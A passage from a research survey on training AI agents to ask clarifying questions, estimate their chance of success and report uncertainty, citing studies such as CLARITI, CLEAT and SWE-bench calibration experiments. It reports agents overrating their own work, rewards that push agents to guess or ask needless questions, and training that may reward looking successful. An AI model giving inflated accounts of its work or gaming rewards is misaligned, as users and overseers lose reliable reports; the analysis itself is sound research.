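An agent can only ask the user the right questions if it can tell which missing details matter. Instructions in a prompt do not reliably give it that skill, but training can improve it. In tests with simulated users, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to write questions about as useful as GPT-5's. There is much less evidence from real people, and some of the rewards researchers use could teach an agent to ask too many questions.

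### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers train chatbots partly by having raters compare possible replies to a conversation, then making the model more likely to give the kind of reply they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions because raters judge only the next reply. A rater may prefer "I have merged the duplicate customers" to "Should I merge people who share an e-mail address?" because the first looks like finished work and the second like a delay. The rater never learns that the merge combined the accounts of couples, or that asking would have led to a better one. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite earlier research in which models given more of this training asked fewer follow-up questions.

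Developers also train agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high reward. The reward often comes from an automatic test. Suppose the test gives 1 for a correct merge and 0 for anything else. A guess that is right 70% of the time earns 0.7 on average. Stopping and making a wrong merge both earn 0, although the wrong merge does far more harm. If the training environment has nobody to answer questions, asking also earns 0, so the agent learns to guess.

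Adding a simulated user helps, because asking then earns 1 on average. But training still only weakly teaches the agent when to ask. As Trinh and colleagues point out, a lucky guess scores the same as a result the agent confirmed, and here seven in ten guesses are lucky.

### Rewarding what follows the question

In 2024, several groups tried to fix this by simulating the rest of the conversation. In STaR-GATE, a Questioner model talks to a Roleplayer model that plays a person with particular tastes. GPT-4, which can see a description of that person, writes an ideal answer to their request. The Questioner holds ten conversations about each request, and each conversation's reward is the probability that the original model would then give the ideal answer. The researchers then train the Questioner on its best conversations. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers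 to the original model's on 72% of everyday requests, such as which wine to serve with steak.

Zhang and colleagues simulated several users who asked the same ambiguous factual question but meant different things by it. Each user replied to the model's clarifying question, and the model then gave a final answer. Training favoured whichever first reply, a question or a direct answer, led to the right result for the most users, with ties going to the direct answer. A small Llama 2 model that was trained this way and always asked a question first scored 32.8 out of 100 for the accuracy of its final answers. It scored 28.3 when the training signal came instead from a model that predicted ordinary ratings of single replies.

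Chen, Sun and colleagues' *Learning to Clarify* (2024) introduced action-based contrastive self-training, or ACT. ACT starts with conversations labeled with the right move, either asking or answering. If the model makes the wrong move, its reply becomes an example to avoid. If it makes the right move, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model answers, and the whole exchange becomes an example to imitate or avoid, depending on how good the answer is.

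Learning to ask better questions was easier than learning when to ask them. When Zhang and colleagues let their Llama 2 model choose between asking and answering, its choices matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same overall share of questions.

### Questions that are useful and answerable

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, first measured which missing information does the most damage, then used the results to design a reward. They sorted the information missing from software issues into six categories and wrote versions of real issues that left out one to three of those categories. A coding agent that could not ask questions solved 23.7% of 700 such versions, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

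They estimated the importance of each category with Shapley values, which average the difference one factor makes to a result over every order in which the factors could be added. Information about the error, such as an error message, had the highest value at 0.18. Details of how to implement the fix had 0.10, and a description of the expected behaviour had 0.06. The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. The paper also argues that the information people most often leave out is less useful, but its table and text disagree about whether error information or expected behaviour is missing from 65% of vague issues.

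A question helps an agent only if the user can answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the vague version did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or copy ("Share the stack trace"), while unanswerable ones often asked how the program worked internally.

The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

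- the share of questions that the request doesn't already answer
- the share that are specific to this issue and don't repeat one another
- the share that the user can answer
- the average importance of the information requested, with weights based on the Shapley values.

A language model scores the questions in that order, and a set that fails one check earns nothing from the later ones. Otherwise, the model being trained could earn an easy reward by asking for an exit code that the user has already given.

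The researchers used this reward to train CLARITI, a model that writes questions for a separate coding agent before the agent starts work. GPT-5 played the user and answered the questions using the full issue. The table shows results on 250 vague issues.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
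| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, trained without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| No questions, full issue supplied | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI resolved only three more issues than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it achieved about the same success with 41% fewer questions. It recovered three-quarters of the performance lost to missing information. Almost all of the benefit disappeared without the answerability score, and the researchers suggest that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context and make its work worse.

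Only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, roughly the same as for GPT-5. A typical user would face three questions and be able to answer one. Every test issue lacked some information, so the experiment doesn't show whether CLARITI would refrain from asking questions when a request was complete.

### Rewarding an agent for finding gaps as it works

CLARITI asks everything at the start, but some gaps appear only once the agent is working. Trinh and colleagues trained for this case on HiL-Bench. Ask-F1, their combined score for asking relevant questions and closing gaps, gives an agent only one figure at the end of a run, so they replaced it with a reward that also responds to each question:

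R = 0.3 × (relevant questions) − 0.1 × (irrelevant or repeated questions) + (gaps found ÷ total gaps)

In a task with four gaps, an agent that asks one good question about each earns 1.2 + 1 = 2.2. If it also asks ten irrelevant questions, it earns 1.2. An agent that never asks earns 0 even if it guesses everything correctly, so a lucky guess no longer earns as much as asking.

They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 database tasks and, in a separate run, on 120 software tasks. They then compared it with the untrained model on 30 new tasks of each kind. They used the benchmark's usual simulated user, which answers only questions about registered gaps.

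In both domains, a higher proportion of the trained model's questions were relevant, and it closed more gaps and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, but by less than training on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues plot these gains without stating the figures. With 30 test tasks, a single task changes the success rate by more than three percentage points, so small differences are uncertain.

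Trinh and colleagues conclude from the transfer that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. That may be partly right, but the model could have improved in both domains just by learning that something is always missing. The two domains share a question tool and a simulated user, and every task in both has three to five gaps.

### Comparing asking with carrying on

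A question can be useless even when the agent doesn't know the answer, because the agent would have succeeded without it. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help the agent choose, while asking when the user has to arrive may settle the choice.

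Their method rewards the difference that asking makes. For a conversation so far, h, and a possible question, z, the value of the question is

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where Q is the expected score if the agent asks z and then continues, and V is the expected score if it carries on as it normally would. This resembles the value of information, except that it measures what the answer is worth to this particular agent, which may ignore or misuse it. Training works as follows:

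1. The system pauses a simulated conversation and lists up to six things the agent could ask about.
2. It runs the rest of the conversation five times with the same hidden user goal. In two runs the agent carries on as usual. In two it first asks a question that the system predicts will be valuable, and in one it asks a different question.
3. It subtracts the average score of the runs that carried on from the average score for each question. If the runs with a question score 1 and 1, and the runs without it score 1 and 0, the question is worth 0.5. If the agent would have succeeded every time anyway, the question is worth nothing.
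4. These differences train a small controller to predict the value of a question. The scores of the individual runs train the agent itself.
5. The process repeats with the improved agent, because a question may become more valuable as the agent gets better at using answers, or less valuable as it gets better at managing without them.

In use, the controller makes the agent ask the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise the agent carries on, though it can still ask its own questions.

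Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and used a larger Qwen model to simulate the user. One of their tests, IN3, mixes vague and complete instructions and checks whether the agent asks about the vague ones and proceeds with the others. Another simulates travel planning.

| Training | Correct decisions to ask or proceed (IN3) | Travel planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.74% | 26.7% |
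| Reward for task results only | 66.05% | 42.3% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 77.47% | 50.5% |
| CLEAT | 83.95% | 63.7% |

Rewarding task results alone made the agent much better at planning trips but hardly changed its decisions about when to ask, as one would expect if lucky guesses make the training signal less clear. An adaptation of ACT also reached only 66.05% on IN3. An agent trained with CLEAT asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. The agent itself seems to have learned most of this behavior, since removing the controller after training lowered scores by only 0.4 to 6.1 percentage points across six tests.

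Asking did not always fill in what the request left out. After training, the CLEAT agent recovered 68% of the missing details on IN3, weighted by importance, up from 54%. On a set of questions with information removed, it recovered every missing detail in only 35% of cases.

### How training can produce too many questions

If the reward doesn't account for the user's time, the best policy may be to ask about everything. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Llama 2 model that always asked scored 32.8, while the version that could choose whether to ask scored 24.3. Always asking scored higher even on unambiguous questions. GPT-4, which simulated the user, may have contributed to this because it could see the correct answer while writing its replies. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer, but subtler hints could have remained.

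Andukuri and colleagues found a cruder form of the problem. When they trained the Questioner only on its questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking more questions. They prevented this by also training it on its own final answers.

The HiL-Bench reward penalises irrelevant questions only lightly. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total, and a question that doesn't loses 0.1. If a question has probability p of finding a new gap, asking it raises the expected reward when 0.55p exceeds 0.1 × (1 − p), or when p is above about 15%. An agent that maximised this reward would ask questions even if five out of six were irrelevant. A further penalty of 0.2 for every question would raise the threshold to about 46%.

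CLEAT penalizes a question only if the benchmark sets a penalty. Without one, the agent should ask whenever it expects the answer to improve its result, even slightly. On IN3, the agent's accuracy was 85.6% on vague instructions and 83.95% overall, so it must have been below 83.95% on complete ones. This means the agent asked needless questions on more than 16% of the complete instructions.

Developers can reduce over-asking by penalizing each question during training and by including many requests that need no clarification. Choosing the size of the penalty is harder, because some users welcome questions and others delegate to avoid them. An agent trained with one fixed penalty will ask some users too many questions and others too few, unless it can also adjust to a user's stated preference.

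### Do the gains survive with real people?

A model that trains with one simulated user may learn habits that suit only that user. Andukuri and colleagues tested for this by replacing the Roleplayer after training. GPT-4 had preferred the trained model's answers on 72% of tasks, but that share fell to 65% with one replacement and peaked at 62% with another. Weaker role-playing may explain part of the drop. Zhang and colleagues guarded against the problem by using different simulators for training and testing. Huang and colleagues used the same Qwen model for both, and they acknowledge that CLEAT has not yet been shown to work with real users.

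Simulated users also write differently from people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares their communication styles with a measure that is zero when two groups behave identically. In coding conversations, the measure was 0.03 among real users and 0.20 to 0.42 for seven commercial models playing users. In writing tasks, it was 0.33 to 0.51 for the models. This difference in style doesn't prove that training with simulated users will fail with people, but it is a reason to test the trained agents with real users.

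The best human test so far comes from Pranav M R and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions about image requests. They removed details from full image descriptions and rewarded the model for the share of those details it recovered by questioning a simulated user. The simulated users stopped answering at different points, and the model wasn't told when, which gave it an incentive to ask the most valuable questions first.

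In a preregistered study, 76 people then used the assistant in 456 sessions. They wrote their own requests, tried to match a reference image and decided when to stop. With the trained model, they got significantly closer to the reference image than with the original model, answered significantly fewer questions and spent less time. Training on simulated users can therefore help real ones, at least in this task. But the participants had a picture of exactly what they wanted and could easily discard a bad image. The result may not extend to the company with duplicate customers, which may not have decided what it wants and would find it hard to undo a bad merge.

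In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), computing students rated clarifying questions from a new coding assistant and from an ordinary prompted model. Such ratings can show which questions look better, but not which ones lead to better code. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes a survey that asks people whether an agent asked too few or too many questions and how much effort it took to answer them. Developers could use such responses to set the penalty for asking a question, instead of choosing it arbitrarily.

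Real people are unlikely to replace simulated users during training. CLEAT needs the same user to continue a conversation five times from the same point, with no memory of the other versions, and the HiL-Bench reward needs a complete list of the gaps in advance. It is more practical to train with several different simulated users and then test the agent with real people, on both vague and complete requests.

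## How well do agents know whether they have succeeded?

A user who has only an agent's word for a result wants to know how confident the agent is and whether that confidence is reliable. Early research on this question tested language models on single answers, and they could judge their own answers fairly well. Judging success on whole tasks has proved harder, and the accuracy of an agent's estimate depends heavily on when the agent gives it and what it has been able to check by then.

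### From single answers to whole tasks

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measured two kinds of self-knowledge in models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, the model wrote an answer and then judged whether that answer was true or false. In the other, the researchers trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. To get the training data, they sampled 30 answers to each question and counted how many were right.

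After training on trivia questions, the largest model predicted its success on new trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. It did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, with an AUROC of 0.69 on short programming problems and 0.61 on a story-completion test. Its Brier score on the story test was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying "50%" every time. Adding examples of both kinds of question to the training raised the AUROC to 0.88 on the programming problems and 0.85 on the story test. Kadavath and colleagues warned that the model might be learning which questions are hard for anyone rather than what it knows itself.

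A model judging a trivia answer has a complete answer to judge, but an agent estimating its chances before a long task has to predict dozens of its own later decisions and how files, tools and websites will respond to them. Partway through, it can't easily tell whether a mistake is fatal or one it will notice and fix. Even at the end, it judges the work by its own reading of the request, which may be wrong.

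Other signals that predict success can also be mistaken for self-knowledge. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) points out that confidence during a task can be higher for successes because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is near its end. Only the second helps an agent decide whether to trust its current attempt. In recorded runs of a small Qwen model on household, text-adventure and shopping tasks, a predictor given only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.86, presumably because failing agents go on for longer. A fair test of foresight therefore compares attempts at the same task at the same step.

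### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of success at different stages of a task. They had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, and had other copies of each model estimate its chance of success. One copy saw only the task and the code before work began, others saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run, and another reviewed the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code). The estimators could read the code but not run it or its tests.

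The table gives the average estimate at each point, with the AUROC in brackets. The last row is for reviewers prompted to look for bugs.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| 25% of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% of the way | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
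| 75% of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Review of the patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Bug-finding review | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Ordinary reviewers overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Overconfidence was also more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts put it below 30%.

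In all three models, estimates made before the agent started work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, even though the estimator had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers of a finished patch focus on how plausible it looks and less on how hard the task is. In a task involving a browser's dark-mode setting, the early estimator put the chance of success at 45% because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting without looking it up. The reviewer saw a tidy patch, said its "logic seems sound" and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

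The differences are not statistically significant, though. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so neither estimate clearly beats chance. If there were no real difference, the early estimate would still score higher for all three models about one time in eight, and more often if the same tasks mislead all of them. A sample of 100 tasks is too small to establish that seeing the patch makes estimates worse, but the idea is worth testing on more.

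### Doubt that carries no information

Confidence usually fell during the work, dropping between the first and last checkpoints in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude's. Such a drop is a poor warning of failure because it happened in successful and failed runs alike, and the average confidence of the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

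Claude's results also show that calibration alone can mislead. Between the 25% and 75% checkpoints, its expected calibration error improved from 0.31 to 0.21 because its average estimate fell towards the true success rate and then somewhat below it. Over the same period, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, so its estimates became less useful for telling successful runs from failed ones. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but Gemini had only 22 successes.

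An earlier study found that confidence can also rise. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models, after every tool call, to estimate their chance of success on SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed. The two studies' results may differ because of who gave the estimates. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while the midway estimators in the later study were outsiders prompted to look for signs of confusion. More information did not reliably help in either study. Only four of Barkan and colleagues' ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than at the first step.

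### Asking for bugs, and rescaling

The bug-finding prompt changed the reviewer's job from deciding whether the patch was correct to finding what was wrong with it. This lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and reduced the calibration error of all three models, for example from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Each review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

In one task, the agent had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier in its search results. An ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance that the patch was correct. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and noticed that a later function would drop the identifier before the results reached the user. It estimated a 25% chance, and the patch did fail.

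A prompt like this could improve the calibration of overconfident agents simply by lowering every estimate. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether it did more by comparing how much estimates fell on successful and failed patches. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successful patches and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. Larger drops on failed patches are what one would expect if the reviewers were finding real bugs, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.09 and p = 0.18). GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 and 12 points, so the prompt had only lowered them by about the same amount whether or not the patch worked.

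A formula can do that more cheaply. Platt scaling turns a stated confidence s into a new probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b are numbers chosen to fit past outcomes. Applied to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, it brought the calibration error down from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 of the bug-finding reviews.

That result is less impressive than it looks because Kaddour and colleagues do not report testing the formula on separate tasks. If they fitted a and b to the same 100 tasks, a figure near zero was almost guaranteed, because the usual fitting method makes the average rescaled estimate equal the actual success rate. The AUROC is only 0.58, and rescaling normally can't improve it, so most of the rescaled estimates would lie fairly close to 35% and be little help in choosing which patches to recheck. The formula could also be inaccurate on a new project where the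 agent's success rate is different.

None of the prompts produced good probabilities. The best Brier score in the study, 0.26 for Claude's bug-finding reviews, is slightly worse than the 0.25 for predicting 50% every time. Someone who knew only that Claude succeeds on 27% of these tasks, and predicted 27% every time, would score 0.20.

The models' predictions were unreliable even when they agreed. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini also predicted far too many successes when they reviewed each other's patches.

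### Why early signals fail in research tasks

Agents that search for information show a much clearer change over time. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, the largest with a trillion parameters, on three sets of difficult research questions. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls to search the web and read pages, and they stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at each step.

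At the end of a run, agents' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, its AUROC was only about 0.60, and measures based on the probabilities the model gave to each word it wrote did no better. Even 90% of the way through, every signal was below 0.70. Combining several signals didn't help.

Li and colleagues trace this to agents changing direction. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence. It then tried the Nobel laureate clue, and finally combined the two. That last search led to the right man, but the agent's confidence was then 55%, its lowest in the run. Its earlier confidence figures were for searches it later abandoned.

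Changes of direction were common. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, 87% of runs contained at least one, and the average was 8.5 per run. In the five steps before an agent's last change of direction, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15. Within five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. An agent can't wait for its last change of direction, because it doesn't know at the time which one will be the last.

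Coding agents are less free to start over, because the commands they run change files and those changes remain. Three of the models also attempted tasks in TerminalBench 2.0, where agents work through a command line. They changed direction less often there. The AUROC of their confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end.

These final figures are much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 for ordinary patch reviews, though the comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different models and tasks. A research agent can compare its answer with every clue in the question, and an agent at a command line can run its program, but the patch reviewers had to judge by reading. This difference seems important, and confidence probably becomes informative when the agent has been able to collect evidence about the result.

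The research agents were still overconfident. At the end of a run, their average confidence was 65% and the calibration error was 0.34. But their final confidence was useful for deciding when to try again. Li and colleagues restarted the task whenever final confidence was below 90% and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, this produced more correct answers than making the agent pause and replan whenever its confidence fell during the run.

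### Models from the second half of 2026

The newest measurements suggest that the tendency to overestimate success varies between model families and even between successive models. In mathematics, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed conjectures that were already settled or not clearly stated, which left 87. The model gave these an average probability of 62% but settled only nine (10%).

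The model's ranking of the conjectures was better than its probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled four of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start at the top of the list. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof. The way the model chose the problems also exaggerates its overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems that look easiest to it will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

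In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch and then score their own work from 0 to 100. They compared these scores with the percentage of hidden tests that each program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes scored its work in the mid-90s when the program passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points, and gave 86 to each of two programs, which passed 99.5% and 96.7% of the tests.

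This doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 judges its own work better, because its programs passed about 97% of the tests on average, which leaves very little room to overestimate. An agent that guessed 85 every time would underestimate its score if its programs were nearly perfect and overestimate it if they were mediocre. On one especially hard program, both newer models realised that the work had gone badly and guessed about 70, but the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

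In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before taking any action, and all of them overestimated. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 points. On a harder benchmark, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence band, where its confidence averaged 98% and about 83% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. The exact gaps between confidence and accuracy depend on how the researchers marked disputed answers, but confident wrong answers were common under every marking scheme they tried.

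### Signals other than the stated figure

A developer who has access to a model's internal activations can also use them, and not only what the agent writes, to predict whether it will succeed. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a whole run would succeed from the model's activations at the moments when the agent settled on an action. Over three coding models and three kinds of task, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for predictions based on the probabilities of the words the agent wrote.

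Mammen and colleagues kept the test runs separate from the training runs, so their results don't have the weakness of the rescaling figure. However, the models were small, no run lasted more than ten turns, and the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of task. They also didn't compare the probes with simply asking the agent how confident it was.

Another approach is to run the same task several times and check whether the results agree. Li and colleagues tested ten versions of this, with eight runs per task, on two models and three question sets. In four of the six combinations, the final confidence a model stated in a single run did better than all ten versions. Repetition did better only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where its best version scored 0.82 for GLM-4.7, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence. Eight runs also take about eight times as much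 computation as one.

Repeated runs can't expose a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent takes "duplicate customers" to mean "same e-mail address" in every run, it will produce the same merge list each time, and the agreement will look like evidence that the list is right.

### Confidence and action

Agents make worse decisions when they act on poor estimates of their chance of success. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering agents a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. An agent that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed, and the researchers chose the tasks so that it would succeed on half of them. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly all the contracts, even after repeated failures, and made almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half and made a profit, but it became more cautious overall without getting better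 at recognising which tasks it could do.

All the models made roughly sensible choices given their own estimates. Their main problem was that those estimates were too high, which better reasoning about risk wouldn't have fixed.

Other experiments have found a gap between what a model says and what it does. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models questions that nobody can answer reliably in advance, such as whether Bitcoin would be worth more in 30 days. A model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. In 40 stock-market cases, the models answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54% when they also saw a panel of market indicators.

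To test whether the information on the panel mattered, Aggarwal replaced all its figures with plausible ones from a different date. Across 24 market events, the models answered 36.8% of the time with the substitute figures and 37.6% with the real ones. They answered 24.5% of the time with a much shorter panel, which Aggarwal calls "no panel" although it included a price and a few indicators.

These averages combine models that behaved very differently. Three Claude models answered 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with either full panel, so they account for most of the effect. Three other models answered nearly every time, and four never did, although one of those four mostly produced output that the scoring program couldn't read.

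The paper's title uses the word "commit", but Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment, even a probability close to 50%, which can be a reasonable answer when the outcome is unpredictable. If only answers at least 15 points away from 50% counted, the commitment rate with the full panel in the 40 stock-market cases would be 7.5% instead of 54%. The average stated probability moved only from about 5 to about 8 points away from 50%, so the experiment is better evidence that a professional-looking display changes whether a model answers than that it makes the model very sure.

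With a short instruction to decide first whether the question was knowable, models answered 10% of the time instead of 54%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent reduced the rate only to 48%. These results don't measure whether agents can predict success on a task. But a neat patch may affect a reviewer in much the same way as a neat panel, and in both cases asking a more pointed question first helped.

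According to *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of self-knowledge, models that could identify their weak subjects better than chance still failed to act on that knowledge in 56% of cases in those subjects. Measuring each model's weak subjects in advance and sending all tasks in them elsewhere worked better. This removes failures in weak subjects by design, but it sends away nearly half of all tasks. Sending away the same number of tasks based on the model's confidence in each one still left a failure rate of about 32% in weak subjects.

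### Which decisions the estimates can support

A confidence estimate made at the end of a research task is good enough to decide which answers to recheck first, but not to decide which to accept without checking. In *Last Step Matters*, about 62% of runs failed on average. A rule that flagged every run with a final confidence below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed. In 100 runs, the rule would flag about 53, of which 47 would be failures. The 47 unflagged runs would include about 15 more failures, so nearly a third of the answers that passed would be wrong.

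Reviewing a patch only by reading it is a weaker guide, with AUROCs not far above the chance level of 0.5. A bug-finding review is still worth having. If it names a specific fault, that description is more useful than the percentage that comes with it, because someone can confirm the fault by running the code.

Estimates of success made before the work starts can help in choosing between tasks, as with the conjectures. A falling estimate partway through a search is a poor reason to stop, since the agent may be about to try something better. In command-line work, a falling estimate may justify a closer look.

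An agent should not use any of these figures unadjusted when calculating whether to act. In the customer database example, a right merge is worth 10 and a wrong one −20. An agent that can neither ask nor draft, and that estimates its chance of success at 73%, would merge because it expects to gain 1.9. If its actual success rate is 35%, like that of GPT-5.2-Codex on the coding tasks, the expected value of merging is −9.5.

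A company that keeps records can get a better estimate by replacing an agent's stated confidence with the success rate of earlier tasks of the same kind on which the agent stated similar confidence. It should check this correction on later tasks and refit it whenever it changes models, because a correction fitted to Claude Opus 4.8, which overrated its programs by 20 points, would make Claude Opus 5's estimates worse. This kind of correction will not reveal that an agent has misunderstood a particular request.

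## Can training make agents report their uncertainty truthfully?

A developer can try to train an agent to state its confidence accurately, and a company can also correct the stated confidence afterwards using records of past tasks. Training works fairly well when the training process can check whether each task succeeded. When nobody can easily check the work, training may instead reward the agent for looking successful.

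### Why grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam in which a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Guessing on such an exam never loses points and may gain some, which was also true for the agent that earned 1 for a correct merge and 0 for anything else.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that admits its doubts will score lower on them than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a software repair either passes the tests or fails. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing is still rewarded whenever the search finds nothing useful.

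*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) combines this argument with one about earlier training. A model that learns from text will make errors about details that appear only once, even if the text itself has no errors. Later training is supposed to correct those errors, but accuracy scores reward the model for guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that such errors are avoidable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure.

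One remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 points for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) A penalty of 2 gives a threshold of two-thirds, which matches the earlier figure for an agent that can only merge the customer records or stop.

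Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and state the confidence threshold in the instructions. A single model could then do well at every threshold by answering more cautiously when the penalty for errors is higher. Their framework doesn't cover ambiguity, though. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. An agent that misreads "duplicate" makes the same kind of mistake, and its confidence may be well above any threshold.

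### Rewarding an accurate probability

When an agent declines to answer, the user learns only that its confidence was below the threshold. To train an agent to give a useful probability, researchers use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine it with the usual reward for a right answer. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, the reward is

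R = Y − (q − Y)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

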